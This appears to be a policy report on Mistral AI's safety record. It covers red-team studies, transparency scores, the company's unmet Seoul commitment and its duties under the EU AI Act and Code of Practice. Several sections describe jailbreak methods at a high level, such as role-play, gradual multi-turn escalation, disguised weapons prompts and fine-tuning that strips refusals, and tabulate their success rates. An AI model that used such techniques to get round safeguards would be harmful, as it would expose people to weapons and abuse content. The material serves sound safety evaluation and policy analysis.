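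The study was small, using thirty prompts and one style of role-play. The tester's margin of error for the 77 per cent refusal rate runs from 59 to 89 per cent. Microsoft researchers tested the same model on the same benchmark and found that 30.5 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, so 69.5 per cent failed, which is within that range. The other companies' models had 8 to 26 billion parameters, so none was similar in size to Medium 3.5. Even so, a rise from 0.04 to more than 0.45 is far too large to be explained by a few unrepresentative prompts.

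This suggests that Mistral taught its newer models to recognise harmful requests in their usual form but not when a character is speaking. A high refusal rate on plain requests can hide a serious weakness. The post predates Large 4, for which Mistral has published its own refusal rates.

A model can also cause harm without anyone trying to break its safeguards, for example by repeating propaganda. In April 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported that Mistral's chatbot Le Chat repeated false claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns in more than half of its tests, according to the OECD's *French AI Chatbot Mistral Amplifies State-Sponsored Disinformation* (2026). NewsGuard tested Le Chat, and the downloadable models might do better or worse without the instructions and tools that Mistral adds to the chatbot.

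### Attacks over several messages

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) compared single prompts with attacks that start with harmless questions and spread a request over a whole conversation. It covered eight open-weight models, and the Mistral model tested was Large 2, from July 2024. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products.

The team sent each model 1,024 single prompts from Cisco's private collection. For the conversations, they defined 96 harmful goals and pursued each with five strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation. Another AI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the attacker's messages and adapted them to the answers over five to ten turns on average. An attack counted as successful if the conversation achieved the harmful goal.

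| Model | Single prompts: attack success | Conversations: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Mistral Large 2 did worst in both parts, but Meta's and Alibaba's models were close behind in the conversations. The larger gap was between these models and those from Microsoft, Zhipu, OpenAI and Google. Mistral stood out more on a family of attacks that Cisco calls semantic manipulation, which succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time against Large 2 and 31.5 per cent against Llama, the next worst. In conversations, attacks may have succeeded less often against Google's model partly because it has only about a billion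 parameters and may struggle to give useful help with anything complicated.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, also judged whether the attacks in conversations had succeeded. Chang and colleagues warn that the results may include false positives and negatives. Since the same judge assessed all eight models, the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates. The paper gives a total of 499 conversations across all models, or about 62 for each. The true number was probably higher, because some results for individual strategies, such as 94.78 per cent, are impossible with so few.

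Chang and colleagues suggest that companies such as Mistral, Meta and Alibaba put capability first and left safeguards to whoever deploys the model. For Mistral, they cite the Large 2 model card, which has the same notice about missing moderation as the Mistral 7B card. This explanation is plausible, but the team based it on the companies' documents and did not examine how any of them trained their models.

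Closed models can fail in the same way. In May 2026, two of the Cisco researchers published a follow-up on closed models, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it covered 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Attacks over several messages succeeded between 7.9 and 88.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and single prompts between 2.2 and 64.9 per cent. The highest rate for attacks over several messages was slightly above Llama 3.3's, and the highest single-prompt rate was about three times Mistral Large 2's. Large 2's 92.8 per cent remained the highest rate for attacks over several messages in either study, although the second study tested newer models.

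### Weapons questions without images

Five months after the Pixtral report, researchers from the same company returned to the subject of CBRN weapons, this time with text alone. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested ten models between April and June 2025, using 200 prompts of their own and 180 from an existing benchmark. They sent each prompt in plain form, in a disguised form that keyword filters would miss, and inside a nested role-play. Two people rated every answer, and a third step settled disagreements. The raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

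Mistral Small gave unsafe answers to between 89 and 96 per cent of the researchers' own prompts, depending on the form of the prompt. This was the worst result of the ten models. Claude Opus 4 had the best, at 2 to 28 per cent. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick gave unsafe answers to 17 per cent of the plain prompts but 86 per cent of those with role-play. The same figures for OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 were 27 and 84 per cent.

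Mistral Small therefore stood out mainly on plain requests, answering at least 89 per cent of them, while most of the other models refused the majority. Role-play got almost every model to answer, so the gap there was small. This suggests that the images in the Pixtral test may not have mattered much, since Mistral Small, which dates from the same period, answered most plain requests.

The ratio between two models' rates again depends heavily on the attack. Mistral Small's lowest rate is about 45 times as high as Claude Opus 4's (89 and 2 per cent), while its highest rate is 3.4 times as high (96 and 28 per cent). The "60 times" in the Pixtral report would probably have been far smaller if the testers had used an attack that also worked on GPT-4o and Claude.

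Kumar and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe even if the model only repeated harmful content from the prompt. That could inflate the rates of unsafe answers, but probably not by much for Mistral, whose models more often gave harmful content directly and without warnings. The team tested "mistral-small-latest", a name that points to whatever version Mistral is serving at the time, so readers can't be sure which downloadable version that was.

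### Everyday requests and the effect of a filter

The broadest test is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*, it uses more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of harm, and model developers did not see the prompts in advance. The categories include weapons, child sexual exploitation, defamation, privacy and unqualified medical advice. Each prompt is a single message written as if by a malicious or vulnerable person with at most moderate knowledge.

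In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the grades depend on how many answers break the rules compared with a reference, which combines the two best small open-weight models. These are the results in English for models without an added filter:

| Grade | Rule-breaking answers, compared with the reference | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
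| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | Mistral Large 24.11, Ministral 8B | None |
| Poor | More than 3 times | OLMo 7B | None |

Mistral's two models did worse than those from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and better only than OLMo. But the gap is much smaller than in the Pixtral report. A model rated "Fair" breaks the rules at most three times as often as the reference, and one rated "Good" at least half as often. So Mistral Large, rated "Fair", gave at most six times as many rule-breaking answers as GPT-4o, rated "Good".

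The two results are compatible because MLCommons used ordinary messages about many kinds of harm, while the Pixtral testers used disguised attacks in two of the most serious areas. An overall grade can also hide a bad result in a single category. MLCommons warns of substantial uncertainty, partly because other AI models judge the answers.

On the same benchmark, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B both rose from "Fair" to "Good" when a moderation tool checked their answers. In the French version, MLCommons graded Mistral Large with moderation "Very Good". It graded Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini "Good", but tested them without moderation.

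## What Mistral had promised and disclosed before the EU duties applied

A month after signing the child-safety pledge with Thorn, Mistral made a broader promise about severe risks from AI by joining the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, as an AI summit opened in Seoul, that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Mistral as a signatory, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

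Mistral's main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By June 2026, it still had not published one.

### What the signatories promised

The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered promises. In the most demanding one, each company promised to set out the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold, and give examples. Thresholds had to be clear enough for someone to check whether a model had crossed them.

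For example, a company might decide not to accept a model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. In its framework, it would explain why it chose that threshold and which safeguards it would add as its models approached it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

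The signatories also promised to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models for severe risks, to give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws, and to protect unreleased weights. They could keep details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but they would still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The exception could justify leaving parts out of a framework, such as the questions in a weapons test, but it is hard to see how it could justify publishing no framework at all.

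### The missing framework

In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, counted twelve companies with a policy of this kind (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Ten were among the 16 original signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not yet published a framework, namely Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

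The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent check and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its entry for Mistral reads "No Public Safety Framework" and notes that the company had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing one. The evidence cutoff was four months before the preview of Large 4, so the finding does not rule out a later framework. The Code of Practice separately requires a safety framework from companies whose models pose systemic risk.

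Seven experts graded nine companies for the institute's index, and Mistral came last, with an F and a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. The grade is weaker evidence than the missing framework, because the institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and its reviewers also marked companies on their military work and how their leaders talk about human extinction. The reviewers were also more lenient with Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which got a D- for safety frameworks where Mistral got an F, although neither had a public framework either. The institute explained that the two companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. Mistral could have asked for similar credit for the EU's rules.

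Mistral does not appear to have publicly explained why it missed the deadline. It could have done so in the Future of Life Institute's survey of companies' safety practices, but it was not among the five companies that answered.

One likely reason is that Arthur Mensch doubts these risks. He told *Le Monde* in February 2026 that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics", and he believes some large companies exaggerate them to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. In 2024 he said there was little scientific evidence for such risks, including the risk that language models can help make biological weapons. Despite his doubts, Mistral could have written a safety framework with high thresholds and published the tests showing that its models were far below them.

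Mistral could also argue that the promise never applied to it, because the commitments cover only "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and its models have usually trailed the top American systems. But Cohere, Naver and G42 do not build the most capable models either, and all three published frameworks. Mistral also said in its May 2025 release post for Medium 3, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, that it had designed the model to be "frontier-class".

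The test results in the same post are open to interpretation. In human comparisons of coding answers, Medium 3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-4o but lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 60 to 40. Mistral wrote that the model came close to its much larger competitors.

### How the transparency index works

Medium 3 is also the Mistral model covered by the most detailed outside study of what the company publishes, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has run the index with researchers at other universities since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies.

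The researchers ask 100 questions about each company's flagship model and give one point or none for each. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Each question comes with notes on what counts as an answer and a made-up example of a good one. To get the point for risk evaluation, for instance, a company must publish precise results for most of the risks it has listed. The made-up answer gives an attack success rate for each type of harm, such as 10 per cent for cybersecurity and 1 per cent for harassment.

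Two members of the team scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team then sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week for a first reply. Companies gained almost ten points on average at this stage by clarifying or adding information.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the researchers to score. Mistral did not, so the researchers searched its website, documentation and papers. They also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources, and for Mistral it found extra material on 12 of the 36 questions about use and monitoring. A careless search is therefore unlikely to explain the low score.

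The team prepared the reports in May and June 2025, just before the EU's duties began to apply in August. It must have added some information later, because Mistral got a point for its government commitments, which included the Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments.

### Eighteen points out of 100

Mistral scored 18, ranking 11th of the 13 companies, ahead of only Midjourney and xAI, which scored 14 each. The average was about 41. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than the rest, so Mistral scored well below what its signature might suggest. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses, so Mistral's focus on business customers does not explain its low score.

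Mistral got no points on the 34 questions about what went into the model. It says on its help page, "We do not communicate on our training datasets". Mistral also did not disclose how much computing power it used in training, the figure that decides whether the AI Act presumes a model to pose systemic risk. It did not name the provider of that computing power either, though nine of the 13 companies named theirs.

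It earned six points for the model and its release, and 12 for use and monitoring. Most of the 12 were for terms of service, usage rules and tools for customers. One was for the optional guardrail prompt from 2023, which Mistral's help page still recommended. Mistral published nothing about whistleblower protection, any body that reviews models before release, or how often it acted against users who broke its rules.

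Mistral had scored much higher a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives Mistral's 2024 total as 55, three points below that year's average. Mistral has no 2023 total because the index's first edition did not include it.

The scores of 55 in 2024 and 18 in 2025 are hard to compare because the two editions used mostly different questions. Of the 100 questions in 2025, nine were unchanged, 55 were new, and 36 came from older questions that were rewritten, split or merged. The scoring also became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for.

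The way the researchers got their information also changed. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies could use these reports to reveal things they had never published, and did so for 16.6 questions on average. Mistral's 55 points may therefore include answers it gave only because the researchers asked.

Still, stricter questions cannot account for the whole drop. Of the nine companies in both editions, two, IBM and Writer, improved. Amazon lost two points, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, the most of any. Anthropic is the most useful comparison because it also stopped writing its own report but lost only five points. The researchers could find much of what they needed in documents it had already published, such as its long system cards. Mistral had no equivalent for Medium 3. The 2025 score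 is probably a better guide to what a customer or journalist could find out about a Mistral model without the company's help.

### The questions about risk

Mistral got one point across the eleven questions that deal directly with risks and safeguards. The last column shows whether a company could have earned each point simply by stating that it had no such measure.

| Question about Medium 3 | Score | What Stanford CRFM found | Point for answering "none"? |
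|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks did Mistral consider while developing it? | 0 | Categories from the separate moderation service, but no list for this model | No |
| What did its risk tests find? | 0 | Nothing | No |
| Can outsiders repeat those tests? | 0 | Nothing | No |
| Who outside the company tested it before release? | 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| Whom did Mistral hire to test for risks? | 0 | Nothing | Yes |
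| Which safeguards did Mistral train into it? | 0 | The moderation service, which is not part of the model | Yes |
| Which risk is each safeguard meant to reduce? | 0 | The child-safety pledge, but no particular safeguard | Yes |
| How well do the safeguards work? | 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| Can outsiders repeat the tests of the safeguards? | 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| How does Mistral protect the weights from theft? | 1 | Confidentiality rules, watermarking and security measures | Yes |
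| What level of risk would delay or stop a release? | 0 | Nothing | Yes |

Several of these questions overlap with what Mistral had promised in Seoul. It had agreed to set thresholds and explain how outsiders help assess its models, but a year later it had published neither for its flagship model.

The one point is for protecting Mistral's own property. In its terms of service, the company calls its model weights "highly confidential" and tells customers who receive them to keep them secure. It also says it watermarks those copies so it can trace them. Theft of the weights would be a safety problem too, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards. But the point is irrelevant to Mistral's open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

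The researchers counted the same watermark again as a way to detect AI-written text. This looks like a mistake in Mistral's favour, because the terms describe a watermark for tracing copies of a model and do not mention the text the model generates.

Three more odd points were for disclosing whether Mistral pays people for finding flaws in its models, has a procedure for reporting flaws, and promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith. Mistral's terms of service forbid customers to carry out "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products. Stanford CRFM concluded that the answer to all three questions was no, and gave Mistral the points because it had made this clear. In Seoul, however, Mistral had promised to encourage outsiders to look for flaws. Researchers can test a downloaded model such as Mistral 7B without accepting the terms of service,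 but they couldn't download Medium 3.

### What the index cannot show

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public answer. Mistral may have tested Medium 3 thoroughly for help with weapons and not published the results, or it may not have tested for that at all, and the score would be zero in both cases. As the table shows, Mistral could have gained a point on seven of its ten zeros by stating that it had no such testers, safeguards or thresholds. That would have raised its total from 18 to 25 without making the model any safer.

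The scores also do not depend on how good the published results are, so a company that reported a high attack success rate would get the same point as one that reported a low rate. The researchers do not check whether a company does what it announces. Mistral got a point for its plans because it wrote in May 2025 that it was working on something "large" over the next few weeks. The next Large model, Large 3, came out in December.

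Medium 3 is also an unusual choice for judging a company known for open weights. Wan and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Mistral's was Medium 3, which was proprietary, so Mistral lost the point for publishing weights. It also scored nothing for describing the model's size and design, much of which anyone can read from the files of an open-weight model.

An open-weight flagship would probably have earned Mistral a few more points. It would not have changed the ten zeros on risk, because nobody can tell from the weights which dangers a developer considered or what its tests found. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all published the weights of their flagships and scored only 26, 32 and 31. IBM, whose Granite 3.3 is also open-weight, scored 95, the highest total in the index's history.

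## What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require Mistral to disclose, and to whom

Until August 2025 Mistral decided for itself what to tell people about its models. The AI Act then gave it legal duties, but most of the required documents go to regulators or to companies that build on a model. Of the four standard duties for general-purpose models, only one produces a public document, which covers training data. Mistral has no legal duty to publish safety tests of a model that doesn't pose systemic risk. If a model does pose systemic risk, Mistral must test it for that risk, and under the Code it reports the results to the European Commission and may have to publish a summary.

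### The duties and who receives the results

Article 53 of the Act applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Uploading a model to a public site for the first time or opening it to users through the company's own servers counts as putting it on the market. When Mistral posts weights on Hugging Face, Mistral is the provider, not Hugging Face.

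Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, current to 27 July 2026, a provider must:

- (a) keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request
- (b) give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have reserved their rights
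- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, and assess and reduce risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

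The table combines these duties with what the Code adds for companies that have signed it.

| Duty | Public | Customers who build on the model | Regulator on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | No | No | Yes |
| Information for builders, Article 53(1)(b) | No, but the Code encourages it | Yes, without having to ask | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | No duty to publish | No | Yes |
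| Summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes, the public version | Yes, the public version |
| Tests and risk assessment, Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk | No separate duty | Yes, and the main report goes to the AI Office without a request |
| Serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | No | No | The provider must report them without a request |
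| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | At most a general description | No | Yes, and the main report covers it |

The customers in the third column are companies that build a model into their own products. People who download a Mistral model to use at home, journalists and outside researchers have no right to this information. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets, so when Mistral gives the AI Office a test result, that doesn't make it public.

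According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold for training compute, or of it becoming clear that the model will meet it. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model is not among the most capable and should not count as a systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the Article 55 duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

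### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts a provider from two of the four basic duties, (a) the technical documentation and (b) the information for builders, if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it. For models that qualify, Mistral must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

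In July 2025, the European Commission set out its reading of this exemption in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. It reasons that public weights and instructions already provide much of the transparency the documents would, but reveal little about training data or copyright, so the duties covering those two subjects still apply.

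This reasoning works for facts such as a model's size. It is weaker for safety tests, because the exemption removes the duty to record their results for the authorities, even though those results cannot be learned from the weights.

The conditions on the licence are strict. It must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model for free, with few conditions beyond crediting the developer and keeping the same terms. A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, requires large companies to pay, or demands a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Most of Mistral's licences are easy to sort on this basis:

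| Model | Licence | Does the licence meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3, Ministral 3, Small 4 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | Research licence, with a commercial licence for production | No |
| Medium 3 | Proprietary | No |
| Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Depends on the modifications |
| Large 4 | Free, except that businesses selling hosted access need an agreement | Probably not |

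Large 4's special rule for hosting companies closely matches a separate licence for a specific use, which is one of the Commission's examples of a term that disqualifies a model from the open-source exemption. If the rule disqualifies Large 4, Mistral would owe the authorities and its customers full documentation for the model even if it posed no systemic risk.

The guidelines do, however, allow a licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. Mistral could therefore ban weapons work in the licence of an open model without losing the exemption.

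A provider also loses the exemption if it offers a model free to academics but charges businesses, or makes it available only on its own paid platform. The same applies if it collects personal data in return for access, unless it uses the data solely for security. Under the guidelines, Mistral can charge for optional services, such as hosting or adapting a free model, without losing the exemption.

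The provider must also publish minimum information on how to use the model, including its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to integrate it. For an open-weight release, this would normally go in the model card, giving the card a legal function it lacked when Mistral released its first models. A provider that omits the limitations risks losing the exemption, though the Commission has not set a length or a list of harms to cover.

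The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, whatever their licence. An open licence may help people understand how a model works, but it does not reduce the damage the model could do, and the Act defines systemic risk in terms of damage that can spread widely.

### When someone else alters a model

People who retrain Mistral's models do not automatically take on its duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose Mistral trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who used 10²¹ operations to remove its refusals would have used about 0.03 per cent of that, so they would not have to give anyone documentation under these rules, even though the altered copy might be much more dangerous.

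If a company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit drops to a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model, or about 3.3 × 10²². A company that spent 5 × 10²² operations on the same model would be well under the normal limit but over this one. Mistral did not disclose the training compute of Medium 3. If it does not disclose the figure for an open model either, its customers could have duties they would otherwise avoid.

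### The Model Documentation Form and the copyright policy

The Code of Practice turns these general duties into specific documents. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter*, combined duties (a) and (b) in a single Model Documentation Form. A provider can fill it in or record the same information in another way. Each item has crosses showing who may receive it, as in these examples:

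| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Customers who build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Range for the number of parameters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Type and sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main steps in training and reasons for the design | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
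| Hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Some facts that are confidential under the form become public anyway in an open-weight release. A customer building on a closed model with 128 billion parameters would learn only that it has between 100 billion and 500 billion. Mistral published the exact number for Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion.

The form recommends short answers, such as 400 words on the training process and 20 on the model's architecture. It has no section for refusal rates, red-teaming or other tests for harm. Article 53(1)(a) mentions evaluation results, but the Code leaves their detailed description to its safety chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. For other models, a provider could therefore complete the form without giving an attack success rate.

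Customers can ask for further information if they need it to understand a model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act themselves, and the provider must normally supply it within 14 days. A bank that wanted to use a Mistral model in a chatbot could reasonably argue that it needs to know how often the model gives harmful answers. Mistral could still withhold trade secrets, and the commitment does not apply to models that qualify for the open-source exemption.

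The Code's Transparency chapter requires signatories to publish only a contact address where the AI Office and customers can ask for documentation. It encourages them to consider publishing the documentation too. Signatories must also keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, so an investigator could later compare what the company recorded at launch with what it told the public.

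The copyright chapter covers how a company collects data and what its models reproduce. Signatories agree to follow websites' instructions to automated data collectors, not to bypass paywalls, and to exclude known piracy sites from their collection. They must also take steps to prevent their models from copying protected works in their answers and give rights holders a way to complain. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy but does not require it.

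### The safety framework

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Mistral signed the whole Code, but this chapter has no practical effect on a company without such a model. Signing alone therefore did not oblige Mistral to write the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

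If Mistral does have such a model, the Code requires a framework with much the same content as the one promised in Seoul. The company must divide each main risk into tiers, justify which levels of risk it will accept and describe the protections it would add at each tier. It must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions. The framework must also name who is responsible for managing the risks. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a checklist for this part.

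Mistral's Seoul commitment and the Code differ mainly in who receives its framework. In Seoul, Mistral promised to publish it. The Code requires Mistral to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework internally. Mistral must approve it no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

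Every framework must cover four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- people losing the ability to control or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers.

Companies also have to look for other risks, and Samwald and colleagues give child sexual abuse material as one example. The 2025 tests of the Pixtral models covered only weapons and child exploitation, but anyone writing a framework for an advanced Mistral model would have to consider all of these risks.

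That assessment should account for open weights, because the chapter lists how a company releases a model and how easily someone can remove its guardrails among the possible sources of risk. The chapter also defines a "model" as including the most advanced versions with few or no protections. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore assess what the model could do for someone who has removed both the filters and the refusals, and not rely on tests it ran with its server filters on.

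### The Model Report and its public summary

The Model Report applies the framework to one model. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, describes the protections and their limitations, outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. A company that used no independent evaluator must show that it met the Code's conditions for doing without one.

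The report is due when the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and submits an interim version at once. Mistral opened the preview of Large 4 on its own servers on 6 October 2026, which under the guidelines put the model on the market. If Large 4 counts as a systemic risk, the full report would have been due that day, or on 27 October with the longest delay. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, so the AI Office would have had the full report for at least two days while Mistral could still withhold them.

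For its most capable models, a company normally has to update the report at least every six months, or sooner if it learns that its original assessment was wrong. For an open-weight model, the company may have to explain to the AI Office that older, less safe copies are still in use.

The public may see much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. A model already on the market when the Code came out can serve as that reference if the company knows enough about it.

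A company can therefore comply without publishing anything like a system card, at least if the AI Office accepts that a summary is unnecessary. That would be hard to argue for an open-weight model. The Code's stated purpose for publishing a summary is to reduce risk, and a summary would help do that by letting people who host their own copies choose suitable protections.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that a company can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because the Code lets the company decide what counts as an adequate justification. The paper proposes that the next version of the Code list the points at which companies make value judgments, such as when to stop testing, and require them to disclose each one. That would make companies easier to compare, although the AI Office would still have to judge whether their choices were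 good.

### Incident reports and open weights

Signatories must also report serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk. The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and it depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
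| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident. A final report is due within 60 days after that.

These deadlines work best for a model that runs on its developer's servers, where the company can check its logs. Mistral may never learn that someone used a downloaded copy in an attack, and the deadlines would not start running until it did. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by having companies monitor police and media reports, social media and research papers, and tell users where to report problems. This is a reasonable substitute, but it depends on a victim or investigator identifying the model the attacker used.

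### What signing does in law

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a company signs the Code. Signing only gives the company an accepted way to show that it complies. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the full Code, including Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also publish weights, are not on the list.

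Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act, as both chapters state. The Act grants a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised European standards, and the Code is a temporary tool until those standards exist. Signing still has practical benefits, because the Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code, trusts them more at the outset and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

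A company that doesn't sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission expects it to explain its methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and warns that it may get more requests for information and for access to its models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show its compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways.

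The Code lets small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps" use simpler procedures, but Mistral is probably too big to qualify. The EU's standard definition of a small mid-cap excludes companies with both an annual turnover above €150 million and a balance sheet above €129 million, and Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026.

### How Mistral came to sign

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, but had no separate duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add some, and Mistral, then two months old, soon began lobbying against them. One of its advisers was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

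Arthur Mensch argued on X in November 2023 that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. This extended his view that application makers are responsible for safety. The same month, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted codes of conduct instead, with a model card for each model and no penalties at first.

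In December 2023, negotiators reached a compromise that kept general-purpose models in the law but gave open-source releases lighter duties and applied the heaviest duties only to the most capable models. Mistral failed to keep its models out of the Act, but the open-source exemption suits a company that releases many of its models' weights. It is hard to tell how much Mistral's lobbying contributed to this outcome, since three governments and much of the open-source community wanted something similar.

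On 3 July 2025, a month before the rules took effect, Mensch and more than 40 other heads of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI. The Commission refused and published the Code on 10 July. Mistral announced almost immediately that it would sign.

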